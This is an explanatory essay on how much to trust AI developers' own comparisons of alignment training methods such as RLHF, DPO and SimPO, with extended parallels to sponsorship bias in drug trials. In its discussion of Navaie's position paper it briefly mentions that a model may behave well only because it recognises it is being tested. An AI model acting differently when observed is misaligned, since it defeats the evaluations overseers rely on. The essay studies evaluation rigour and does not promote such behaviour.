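# How Much to Trust Developers' Own Comparisons of Alignment Training Methods

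## What a developer's comparison of alignment methods consists of

An alignment training method is a procedure that changes an AI model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the model behaves as its makers intend. The method's developer is the company or research team that created it. Developers seldom publish a method without an experiment comparing it with one or more older methods, called baselines, and they usually report that the new method did better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) counts dozens of competing methods for language models, many of them from the past few years and presented as improvements. Judging such an experiment requires knowing roughly what the methods do.

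### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a vast collection of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable as an assistant. When given a question, it may answer it, or it may write more questions of the same kind.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method that later papers use as a reference point. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote the answers they would like to see, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward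 model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and the researchers.

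### DPO and SimPO

RLHF involves several models and a training loop that is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, has the same goal as RLHF: a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. For that goal there is an exact formula linking the best possible model to the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, so that the reward becomes an expression in the model's own probabilities:

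$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The usual statistical model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training pushes down. Write $h(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, measured against the reference model:

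$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss for one pair of answers is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

and DPO minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs in the dataset. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that a rater preferred and $y_l$ the answer that the rater rejected.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
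- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss for this pair is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights.

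Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the loss in three places:

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Meng and colleagues use length normalisation, dividing each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$, to get the average $a(y)$. A plain sum tends to fall as an answer grows, so without this correction training would have to inflate the probabilities of long answers. They also drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation, and add a target margin, $\gamma$, between the two answers. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the values they used for one of their models, average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.5 give a loss of 0.51. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.22, and training would push this pair apart much less strongly.

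Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter chooses before training. SimPO has one more of them than DPO.

### Training on documents and on a written specification

Midtraining comes earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. The premise is that a model picks up expectations about how AI systems behave from its training text, including science fiction, and that more text can shift them. OpenAI's March 2026 blog post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that used 230,000 synthetic documents (news articles, textbook chapters, film plots and the like) in which an AI system faces a choice and takes the aligned action. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants the model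 to have. Training on ordinary chat transcripts followed. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a related version called Model Spec Midtraining uses invented memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss a company's specification from different angles.

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The developers show the model the relevant part of the safety policy, collect its reasoning and answers, and then delete the policy text from these records. Fine-tuning on the records teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it. The developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

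### What a results table leaves out

An invented example shows the form in which most readers meet a comparison:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Older method | 41.2 |
| New method | 46.8 |

These two numbers depend on at least eight choices, all of which the developer makes. The SimPO paper is a good example because Meng and colleagues disclose so much.

1. The starting model. They used four. Two they fine-tuned themselves on open data. The other two came ready-made, and the companies behind them have not published the RLHF procedure.
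2. The training data. The ready-made models wrote five answers to each prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst as the preference pair.
3. The baseline. SimPO competed with eight methods, DPO among them. The authors left PPO to future work.
4. The tuning budget, meaning the number of settings tried and the compute spent before a result was final. Every method had the same four learning rates to choose from. Beyond that, DPO had three values of $\beta$, while SimPO had two of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, or twelve combinations.
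5. The measure. One of their tests, AlpacaEval 2, consists of 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo acts as an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers) and compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo.
6. The number of seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and a second seed gives a slightly different model. One number per method cannot show whether a second run would put the methods in the same order.
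7. The runs that appear in print. A developer may have tried other models, tests or versions first. Meng and colleagues mention some of their preliminary searches. In one, they chose a setting for generating answers by trying it out on DPO and then applied it to every method, which if anything favours the baseline.
8. The wording. Their abstract gives SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 as "up to 6.4 points". That is the largest gap of several. On the ready-made Llama 3 model it was 4.4.

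The choice of baseline can greatly affect what a comparison reveals about a method. OpenAI's announcement of deliberative alignment compares o1, the model trained with the new method, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, partly on internal benchmarks. These products differ from o1 in training data and general ability as well as in alignment method, so readers cannot tell from the gap in scores how much of the gain came from the method.

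### The same choices in a drug trial

In medicine, companies have long run trials of their own products. Smith (2005), who had been an editor at the *BMJ* for almost 25 years, argued in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* that drug companies rarely need to falsify anything. Their trials are often technically better than other people's, and they get the results they want by asking the "right" questions. They can test a drug against a weak competitor or too low a dose of a good one, or measure many endpoints and publish only the favourable ones. Partly in response to poor reporting, journals endorse a checklist of what a trial report must contain. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version, which has 30 items. Most of the choices in a comparison of training methods have a close counterpart in that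 checklist.

| Choice in a comparison of training methods | Counterpart in a drug trial | What a trial report must state under CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Patients enrolled | Eligibility criteria and characteristics of each group |
| Training data | Other care the patients receive (a loose match) | Other care in each group during the trial |
| Baseline | Comparator: placebo, older drug or best rival | The comparator, in enough detail to repeat the trial |
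| Tuning budget | Dose of the comparator | How both treatments were actually given |
| Measure | Primary outcome | Outcomes fixed in advance, with metric and time point |
| Number of seeds | Sample size | How the number was set, and the precision of the result |
| Runs reported | Publication of trials, endpoints and subgroups | Changes to the plan, and which analyses came afterwards |
| Wording | Relative or absolute reduction in risk | Both figures, for yes-or-no outcomes |

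The most useful parallel is between tuning and dose. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes unequal doses of the study drug and its comparator as one of the standard explanations for results that favour a sponsor. Psychotherapy is an even closer parallel because its treatments have no measured dose. According to *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, a researcher's enthusiasm for one treatment may mean that therapists are less committed to the other and that it is delivered less well. A developer's enthusiasm for its own method can likewise leave the baseline poorly tuned, without any intent to cheat.

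Comparisons of training methods differ from drug trials in two ways. First, sample size in a trial means the number of patients, but a machine learning experiment has two samples, the test questions and the training runs. A score based on 805 questions may still describe a single trained model. Second, training runs can take far fewer resources. Li completed about 240 of them, mostly on small models, in about 235 hours of computing on H100 chips (Nvidia's data-centre processors), or roughly an hour each. A drug trial involves hospitals and patients even if the company never publishes it, whereas a disappointing training run leaves no trace outside the developer's own files.

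### Money and allegiance

A developer can have a financial interest in the outcome of a comparison, because a company sells the models it trains and a reputation for safety helps to sell them. A developer can also have allegiance, which is a researcher's commitment to a method, whether or not anyone profits from it. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) looked for allegiance by checking whether an author of a trial had developed the therapy, or had trained or supervised the therapists who gave it. By that test, every developer of an alignment method has allegiance, whether at a university or a company. Academics also face career pressure, because the field rewards novelty and rapid publication, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out.

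Dragioti and colleagues call allegiance a non-financial conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue for a narrower definition. They say a conflict of interest is something a person could in principle give up, as an investigator can sell shares; it biases results in a consistent direction; and its influence can spread far beyond one individual. They argue that intellectual commitments mostly don't meet these criteria, because nobody can give up their scientific training and a scientist can become famous on either side of a question. They also worry that discussing beliefs and rivalries draws attention away from financial interests. As an example of the view they oppose, they cite a Scottish judge who in 2005 found a tobacco company's paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had spent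 their careers on the subject.

Their argument works less well when someone tests a method they invented. The direction of that bias is easy to predict, and having another team run the test can remove it. Financial interest clearly differs from this kind of allegiance only in its reach. A company can fund a whole line of research and decide who gets access to the models, while a professor's allegiance mostly affects the professor's own papers.

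Neither interest implies dishonesty, and allegiance to a method may be partly justified. Researchers can come to prefer a method because it did better in earlier experiments. They may also be better at using it, in which case the advantage in their paper is real but will shrink when less practised people use the method.

### Why readers depend on the developer

Few readers can check a developer's comparison themselves. Meng and colleagues trained on eight H100s, which is modest by industry standards but more than many university groups can spare. Li could not fully fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the hardware available and instead used a less demanding technique that trains a small set of added weights. Both used public models and public data, which makes their work easier to check. OpenAI's midtraining experiment used an internal model about the size of its o4-mini, and one of the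 tests drew on de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Kutasov and colleagues mostly started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models beneath them, whose weights Anthropic does not release. In 2024, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* found that purely academic teams had become less common in the most compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models.

Readers also can't wait for events to settle the matter, as they can with a drug, whose failures eventually show in patients. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that nobody can ethically test an alignment method to the point of failure when the failure might be catastrophic, so the evidence stays indirect.

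A score for SimPO in one paper and a score for a rival method in another do not show which is better, because, as Li notes, developers use different starting models, data and tests. Often the only table that includes both methods comes from the developer of one of them.

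## Three views on how much to trust these comparisons

When the only comparison comes from a method's developer, readers have to decide how far it should change their minds. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows which quantities matter:

$$\frac{P(\text{better}\mid\text{win})}{P(\text{not better}\mid\text{win})}=\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{not better})}\times\frac{P(\text{win}\mid\text{better})}{P(\text{win}\mid\text{not better})}$$

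Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 50% chance that a new method outperforms the baseline. When the method really is better, its developer reports a win 95% of the time. If developers also report a win 20% of the time when the method is no better, a reported win should raise the reader's confidence to 83%. If they do so 60% of the time, confidence should rise only to 61%. People who disagree about developers' comparisons mostly disagree about this rate of false wins and about what a reader can use to estimate it.

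### Discount by default

One view is that a developer's finding that its own method works better is provisional until outsiders have tried to disprove it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 position paper by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, argues for this standard in alignment research.

Navaie argues that alignment claims are harder to establish than most claims in AI papers. Most papers try to show that a system can do something, so a good average is enough. An alignment claim is about what a system will not do, even when someone pushes it. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time looks excellent on a benchmark, but the safety claim is about the other 0.1%. A model might also behave well because it has recognised the test, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for other kinds of claim. Navaie draws on the philosophers of science Karl Popper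 and Deborah Mayo for the idea that a claim becomes credible by surviving severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it were false. One team's success with its own method falls short of that standard, so Navaie thinks results should remain "strictly provisional" until they have survived hostile scrutiny.

The amount of scrutiny depends on the claim:

| Kind of claim | Minimum that Navaie asks for |
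|---|---|
| Early conceptual work | Clearly labelled conjectures, a list of uncertainties, disclosed conflicts of interest |
| Results that steer research | An analysis plan or preregistration, failures reported, materials for replicators |
| A method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failure | Independent replication or adversarial testing, a published attack report, an audit of uncertainty |
| Results that justify deployment | All eight principles of the proposed code, unless a documented information hazard prevents it |

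A claim that chatbot answers improved presumably belongs in the second row, while a claim that a training method makes models less likely to deceive belongs in the third.

Little of this checking seems to happen. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends up to 28%. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations. A separate audit covered eight influential papers, including OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF. The four on preference learning averaged zero out of two for full reporting, which covers failed experiments and conflicts of interest. Navaie did most of that scoring too, using a rubric Navaie designed, and tells readers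 to weigh the figures accordingly.

People who discount by default don't think good methods are enough to solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI companies' evaluations of their own models as often sophisticated and commendably transparent, but concludes that companies "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", for the same reason that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs. The paper proposes its own evaluation method as the independent alternative, so its authors have an interest in that conclusion. In medicine, Bero and Grundy hold that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, including stages that readers of the final paper never see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a similar pattern in tests of AI capabilities, where outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores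 than developers report.

Supporters also think readers discount these comparisons too little. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that people weighing evidence about technology rarely consider industry ties, and that anyone who summarises research for policymakers should give special weight to fully independent work. A specialist interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found it "very problematic" that people trust AI labs because the labs employ the best scientists.

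Views differ on how much less to trust a study when the people behind it have a stake in the result. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a 2023 consensus statement, says regulators should count a study's funding as a separate source of bias, as the US National Academies recommended in 2014, but should not automatically exclude studies because of their funding. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, by former editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, goes further and argues that physicians who develop a product and hold patents or receive royalties should not evaluate it at all. A similar rule for alignment research would exclude most existing comparisons of alignment methods.

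Outsiders can disprove a result only if they have enough access to test it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the companies still control the terms of such arrangements. The commitment also concerns access to models before deployment, which is different from retraining a model to test whether one method beats another.

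### Judge the design, not the author

The rival position is that a comparison with a well-tuned baseline, a sensible measure and honest error bars is sound whoever ran it. University researchers can run careless comparisons too. Developers know their own methods best, and nobody else can run the experiments on the largest models. Even *Studying People to Study AI*, which reports many doubts about industry research, stresses the value of companies' deployment data and research talent. A reader who ignored everything from the large labs would have almost no evidence about how alignment training works at the scale where it matters most.

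The fullest arguments for judging by design come from medicine, where researchers have fought over conflict-of-interest rules for decades. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has a tool for rating a trial's risk of bias. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, presented at a Cochrane symposium, Sterne (2013) argued against marking trials down for industry funding. He pointed out that company trials are usually run by highly skilled professionals following documented procedures, and he saw little evidence that these trials had worse methods or more fraud. *Methodological Quality and Risk of Bias Assessment of Cardiovascular Disease Research* found that industry-funded trials did better on blinding and on concealing which treatment the next patient would get. Sterne thought the problems lay mainly in the outcomes companies leave out, the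 studies they never publish, and their choice of comparator.

Sterne's main example is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. A Merck-funded trial published in 2000 compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but about five times as many heart attacks. The published paper suggested that naproxen protects the heart. All 13 principal authors either worked for Merck or had financial ties to it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne thinks the sponsor's interests probably influenced the choice of comparator, but he also notes that the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face". Anyone who had rejected the trial because of its funding would also have rejected its evidence of harm.

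Sterne calls conflict of interest in medical research "a huge problem" and wants every Cochrane review to discuss it. But he treats it as context, a reason for reviewers to search harder for unpublished results and examine the comparator closely. He also recommends network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many treatments to find the best one, because a company's trial often tests only whether its drug beats one chosen rival. A reader of a training-methods paper could do much the same by asking what happened to the runs missing from the table, how hard the developer tuned the baseline, and whether a stronger baseline existed.

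Some critics object that rules aimed at industry are unfair as well as unhelpful. Rothman (1993) made the accusation of unfairness in his title, *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*. In 2005 the medical journal *JAMA* began to require an independent analysis by an academic statistician for industry-sponsored studies. Rothman and Evans (2006), in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, agreed that companies had often behaved badly, but asked which of the known cases a second analysis would have prevented. They called the policy "inequitable" because academics have biases too and usually escape the intense scrutiny regulators give companies. (Rothman disclosed that his employer did work for drug companies.) *JAMA* dropped the rule in 2013 after finding no significant changes in study results, according to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design,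 conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*. The point about regulators is harder to apply to AI, because a developer's comparison of training methods does not normally go through anything like drug approval.

The dispute resumed when the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum defended ties between physicians and industry in three essays. She told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that nobody gains when others refuse to use robust data from a company-funded trial. According to The New Republic's summary of the essays, she argued that unreasonable prejudice against researchers with ties to drug companies discourages them from working with industry and so holds back research. Vikas Saini, one of her critics, drew a distinction that could also apply to AI. He saw little harm in companies and physicians working together on an idea or a pilot study, but he objected to a company helping to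 design the pivotal trial when it stands to make tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from a positive result.

Another view falls between discounting by default and judging the design alone. Kozlowski (2015), in *Coping with the Conflict-of-Interest Pandemic by Listening to and Doubting Everyone*, borrows a test from the journalist H. L. Mencken, which is to listen "with one ear only" to anyone who would lose something valuable by announcing the opposite of what they now claim. Most developers of a training method would fail this test, and so would most of their academic rivals. Kozlowski accepts that some conflicts, such as funding and employment, may deserve a heavy discount, but he doubts that the most visible conflicts are always the worst. He advises reading everyone sceptically and ignoring nobody, partly because readers can learn something when groups with opposed interests reach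 different results.

### Medicine is a poor model

The first two views rely on medicine's experience. The third is that this experience and the reforms it led to apply poorly to machine learning.

One reason is that these experiments can be easier to repeat than drug trials, which take years and put patients at risk, so a reader who doubts a trial's result can rarely ask for another. Training runs on small models are short; Li's took roughly an hour each. When an experiment can be repeated that quickly, arguing about the motives of the people who ran it first seems a waste of time. Repeating experiments works best for methods with public code and small open models. It doesn't help much with a method that a company has tested only on its own models.

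A second reason is that much of machine learning is exploratory. Hullman (2026) develops this point in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. She discusses proposals to have AI systems that review scientific papers look for signs of quality such as preregistration (publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data). She objects to the signs themselves, so her argument applies equally to a human reader who uses them to judge a comparison of training methods.

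Hullman accepts integrity checks, which establish that a paper is what it is presented as, for example that its citations exist and its code produces the reported numbers. She objects to using signs such as preregistration or successful replication to rank papers by scientific value, when nobody has shown that these signs are reliably associated with that value.

On preregistration, she argues that a result can be valid even if the researcher looked at the data before choosing an analysis, as long as the statistics account for the choices made along the way. Someone who tries twelve settings and reports the best one can adjust for having made twelve attempts, test that setting on data kept aside, or call the result exploratory. Machine learning has advanced largely through rounds of building benchmarks and analysing errors. Shared datasets, released code and ablations (experiments that remove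 one component at a time) have provided an imperfect check on that process. A rule that rewards preregistration would favour questions that are easy to specify in advance.

Replication can mislead in both directions. If a developer leaves the baseline poorly tuned, an outside team that reuses the same settings will find the same gap, and the false result will look more solid. A real improvement can also fail to replicate, because the benchmark is too small or because the original paper overgeneralized a gain that appears only under certain conditions. Hullman also worked out how much a replication is worth under a statistical model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether an exact replication had succeeded helped in judging how strong the original effect was relative to noise, but not in judging whether the effect ran in the reported direction. Machine learning results may behave differently,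 but the example shows that a replication can help answer one question about a result without helping to answer another.

She also worries that if reviewers reward a visible sign of rigour, researchers will put their effort into producing the sign and less into things that are harder to see, such as working out what a test really measures. Reviewers may not check the sign either. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 journal articles in which only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. This is where she differs most clearly from Navaie, who hopes that journals and labs will adopt the proposed code as a "visible badge of rigor". Navaie acknowledges that compliance can turn into ritual and that mandatory preregistration might discourage exploration, and proposes remedies that include random audits and lighter demands on early work.

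Both sides also appeal to the idea of severe testing. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that preregistration does not help anyone see how severely a study tested a claim, if severity is understood in Popper's sense, which centres on the theory. He accepts that it may help with severity in Mayo's sense, which centres on error rates, but not if researchers are allowed to depart from their plan.

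Hullman thinks anyone who relies on a sign of quality should specify what it is evidence of, which decision it should inform and how it could mislead. In one of her examples, a reviewer might assess the claim that a new technique beats earlier ones by counting how many reasonable ways of analysing the data support it. But if every analysis uses the same flawed benchmark, they can all support the claim even if it is false. Requiring consistent gains might also have discouraged early work on language models, when results varied widely from test to test.

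### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could measure.

1. Does a developer effect exist apart from design? If equally well-designed studies still favour whoever made the product, the author's identity tells readers something that the methods section does not. If the difference disappears once design is taken into account, they can judge the design alone.
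2. Do developers leave baselines undertuned? Sterne's worry about comparators and Hullman's example of a false result that replicates both depend on this.
3. Does the choice of measure pick the winner? Where rankings change with the judge or the test questions, a developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find a win somewhere.
4. Are the reported gains larger than chance variation? If a second seed can reverse the order of two methods, the comparison settles little, even when the people who ran it have no stake in the outcome.
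5. Do the gains survive in other hands? People who discount by default expect them to shrink. Hullman's argument allows for the same shrinkage with an innocent cause, such as an improvement that is real but narrower than the original claim.
6. Would registration and outside replication reduce the rate of false wins, and how much exploratory work would they discourage?

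## What medicine has measured about studies paid for by the maker

Medical researchers have worked for decades on the first of those questions, whether readers can learn something from knowing who is behind a study that they can't learn from its design. They usually collect trials, note who funded each one, and count how often the result favored the funder. The sponsorship effect is the difference between a treatment's reported results when its maker pays for the study and when its maker does not.

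### Company trials against all the others

The simplest approach is to compare company-funded trials with other trials. Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, gathered 30 studies that did this. Pooling 18 comparisons from them gave an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). If half of all independent studies favoured a product, that ratio would mean that about 80% of company-funded studies did, which is 1.6 times as often, not four times.

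Poor methods did not explain the gap. Thirteen of the 30 studies also compared the quality of the methods. None found company-funded research to be worse, and four found it better.

The largest review is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017. It covers drugs and medical devices and draws on 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

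These figures are far smaller than 4.05 partly because they are ratios of percentages, while 4.05 is an odds ratio. *Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis of 546 registered drug trials in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of government-sponsored trials. The ratio of those percentages is 1.7, but the odds ratio is 5.7.

Lundh and colleagues also checked the features reviewers normally use to judge a trial's risk of bias, such as how investigators assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of. Company trials did as well as the others on all of these and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and investigators from knowing who received which drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tools cannot explain.

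This supports part of Sterne's case against marking trials down for their funding, since company trials do have sound methods by the usual tests. But it also means that a reader who relies on those tests will miss something. It could still be a matter of design, because the tests don't check whether the rival treatment was strong or given at a fair dose.

Lexchin and Bero co-wrote both reviews, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The gap varies by field. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials from 2013 to 2015, found larger effects in for-profit than in nonprofit trials of treatments for cancer, infections and neurological disease, but not for cardiovascular disease, diabetes or autoimmune disease. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* also found no link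 between industry involvement and effect size in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, so it could easily have missed one.

A more basic weakness of all these studies is that companies and public funders test different drugs against different alternatives. *Randomised trials in context* gives the example of 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The new treatment came out ahead in 74% of the trials with a for-profit sponsor and 53% of those with a nonprofit one. But 60% of the company trials compared the new treatment only with a placebo or no treatment, as did 21% of the publicly funded trials. The companies may also have had better drugs. A raw gap in success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

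### When rival companies test the same drugs

Trials of one company's drug against another's are more informative, because either company may have paid for the trial. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined 192 published trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a non-statin drug. They labelled one drug in each trial the test drug, choosing the newer one when both were statins.

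Companies had declared funding for 95 of the trials. Among these, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were 20 times as high when its maker had paid for the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high. The confidence intervals are very wide (4 to 93 for results and 7 to 168 for conclusions), so the exact figures are unreliable, but even the lower ends are large. *Drug company funding of drug trials greatly influences outcome*, UCSF's announcement of the study, reported the odds ratios as "about 20 times more likely" and "about 35 times more likely", which overstates them.

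When Bero and colleagues compared all the industry-funded trials with the rest, the difference disappeared. This makes sense if the maker of the newer drug biases results one way and the maker of the older drug biases them the other way, because the two biases cancel out when both makers are counted as "industry". A study that compares trials only by whether a company paid can therefore miss a large effect of which company paid.

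More than a third of the trials disclosed no funder, which could in principle have distorted the result. Bero and colleagues worked out that, for this to happen, the rival company would have to have secretly funded nearly all of these trials with favourable conclusions, and the test drug's maker nearly all of the rest.

The best-known example is a psychiatry paper on trials comparing newer antipsychotics with one another, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006). The researchers took 30 abstracts from company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts they picked the sponsor's drug. The proportion was about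 the same among abstracts that had passed peer review (19 of 21). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies had paid for them.

The rate of false wins can be roughly estimated from these numbers. Suppose the sponsor's drug really was better in half of the 30 trials. Even if all 15 of those sponsors reported a win, 12 of the other 15 must have reported one too, so the false-win rate would be at least 80%. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 50% confident that a sponsor's drug was better should be no more than 56% confident after seeing a reported win.

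The assumption that half the sponsors had the better drug is a guess. The raters also counted wins generously, scoring an abstract in the sponsor's favour if it called two drugs about equal but gave the sponsor's drug some minor advantages. One antipsychotic can also relieve symptoms better while another causes less weight gain.

The trials still contained useful information. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. So some of the companies had been right about their drugs, but someone reading a single abstract could not tell which ones. This fits Kozlowski's advice to read everyone sceptically and learn from groups with opposed interests.

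### The same pair of drugs under different funders

The strongest study of the question is *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The economist Tamar Oostrom applied the idea of comparing trials of the same pair of drugs to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all randomised and double-blind.

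One of the pairs was Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993, and Eli Lilly's Prozac. In 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, Effexor was more effective. It was more effective in only one of the three trials with other funding. This is suggestive, but with just three trials on one side, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 12% of the time. Oostrom therefore combined many such pairs in a regression:

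$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Sponsor}_{ij} + \gamma X_{ij} + G_{d,p} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $y_{ij}$ is how well the drug in group $i$ of trial $j$ did compared with the placebo, or with the least effective drug in the pair if there was no placebo. Oostrom put all results on a common scale, in standard deviations.
- $\text{Sponsor}_{ij}$ is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to its authors, and 0 otherwise.
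- $X_{ij}$ covers the rating scale and the period of publication.
- $G_{d,p}$ is a separate constant for each drug in each pair.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

The coefficient $\beta$ is the sponsorship effect. Because of the constants $G_{d,p}$, the regression compares a trial of Effexor against Prozac only with other trials of the same two drugs. A real difference between the drugs doesn't depend on who pays, so it cannot explain why the results change with the funder. Only the 348 trials in pairs whose funding varied contribute to the estimate of $\beta$.

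Oostrom found that a drug did 0.17 standard deviations better when its maker was involved in the trial. That is about half the average advantage of a drug in these trials, which was 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial, on a base of 39%.

The raw averages show the same pattern. In trials comparing two antidepressants, the response rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for the sponsored drug than for its rival. Without their makers' sponsorship, the same drugs had response rates 1.6 points lower than the same rivals.

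The effect was 0.25 in pairs where companies had funded every trial and 0.16 in pairs that included trials with no company funding. We would expect this difference if both sides influence the results, since a neutral funder has no reason to favor either side. The statin trials suggested the same.

The evidence is weaker for antipsychotics, where the estimate was 0.09 and not statistically significant. This is surprising given how one-sided the abstracts were in the study by Heres and colleagues. But Oostrom had far fewer antipsychotic trials than antidepressant ones, and used standard symptom scores, while Heres and colleagues rated the abstracts' conclusions.

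### Whether companies simply back better drugs

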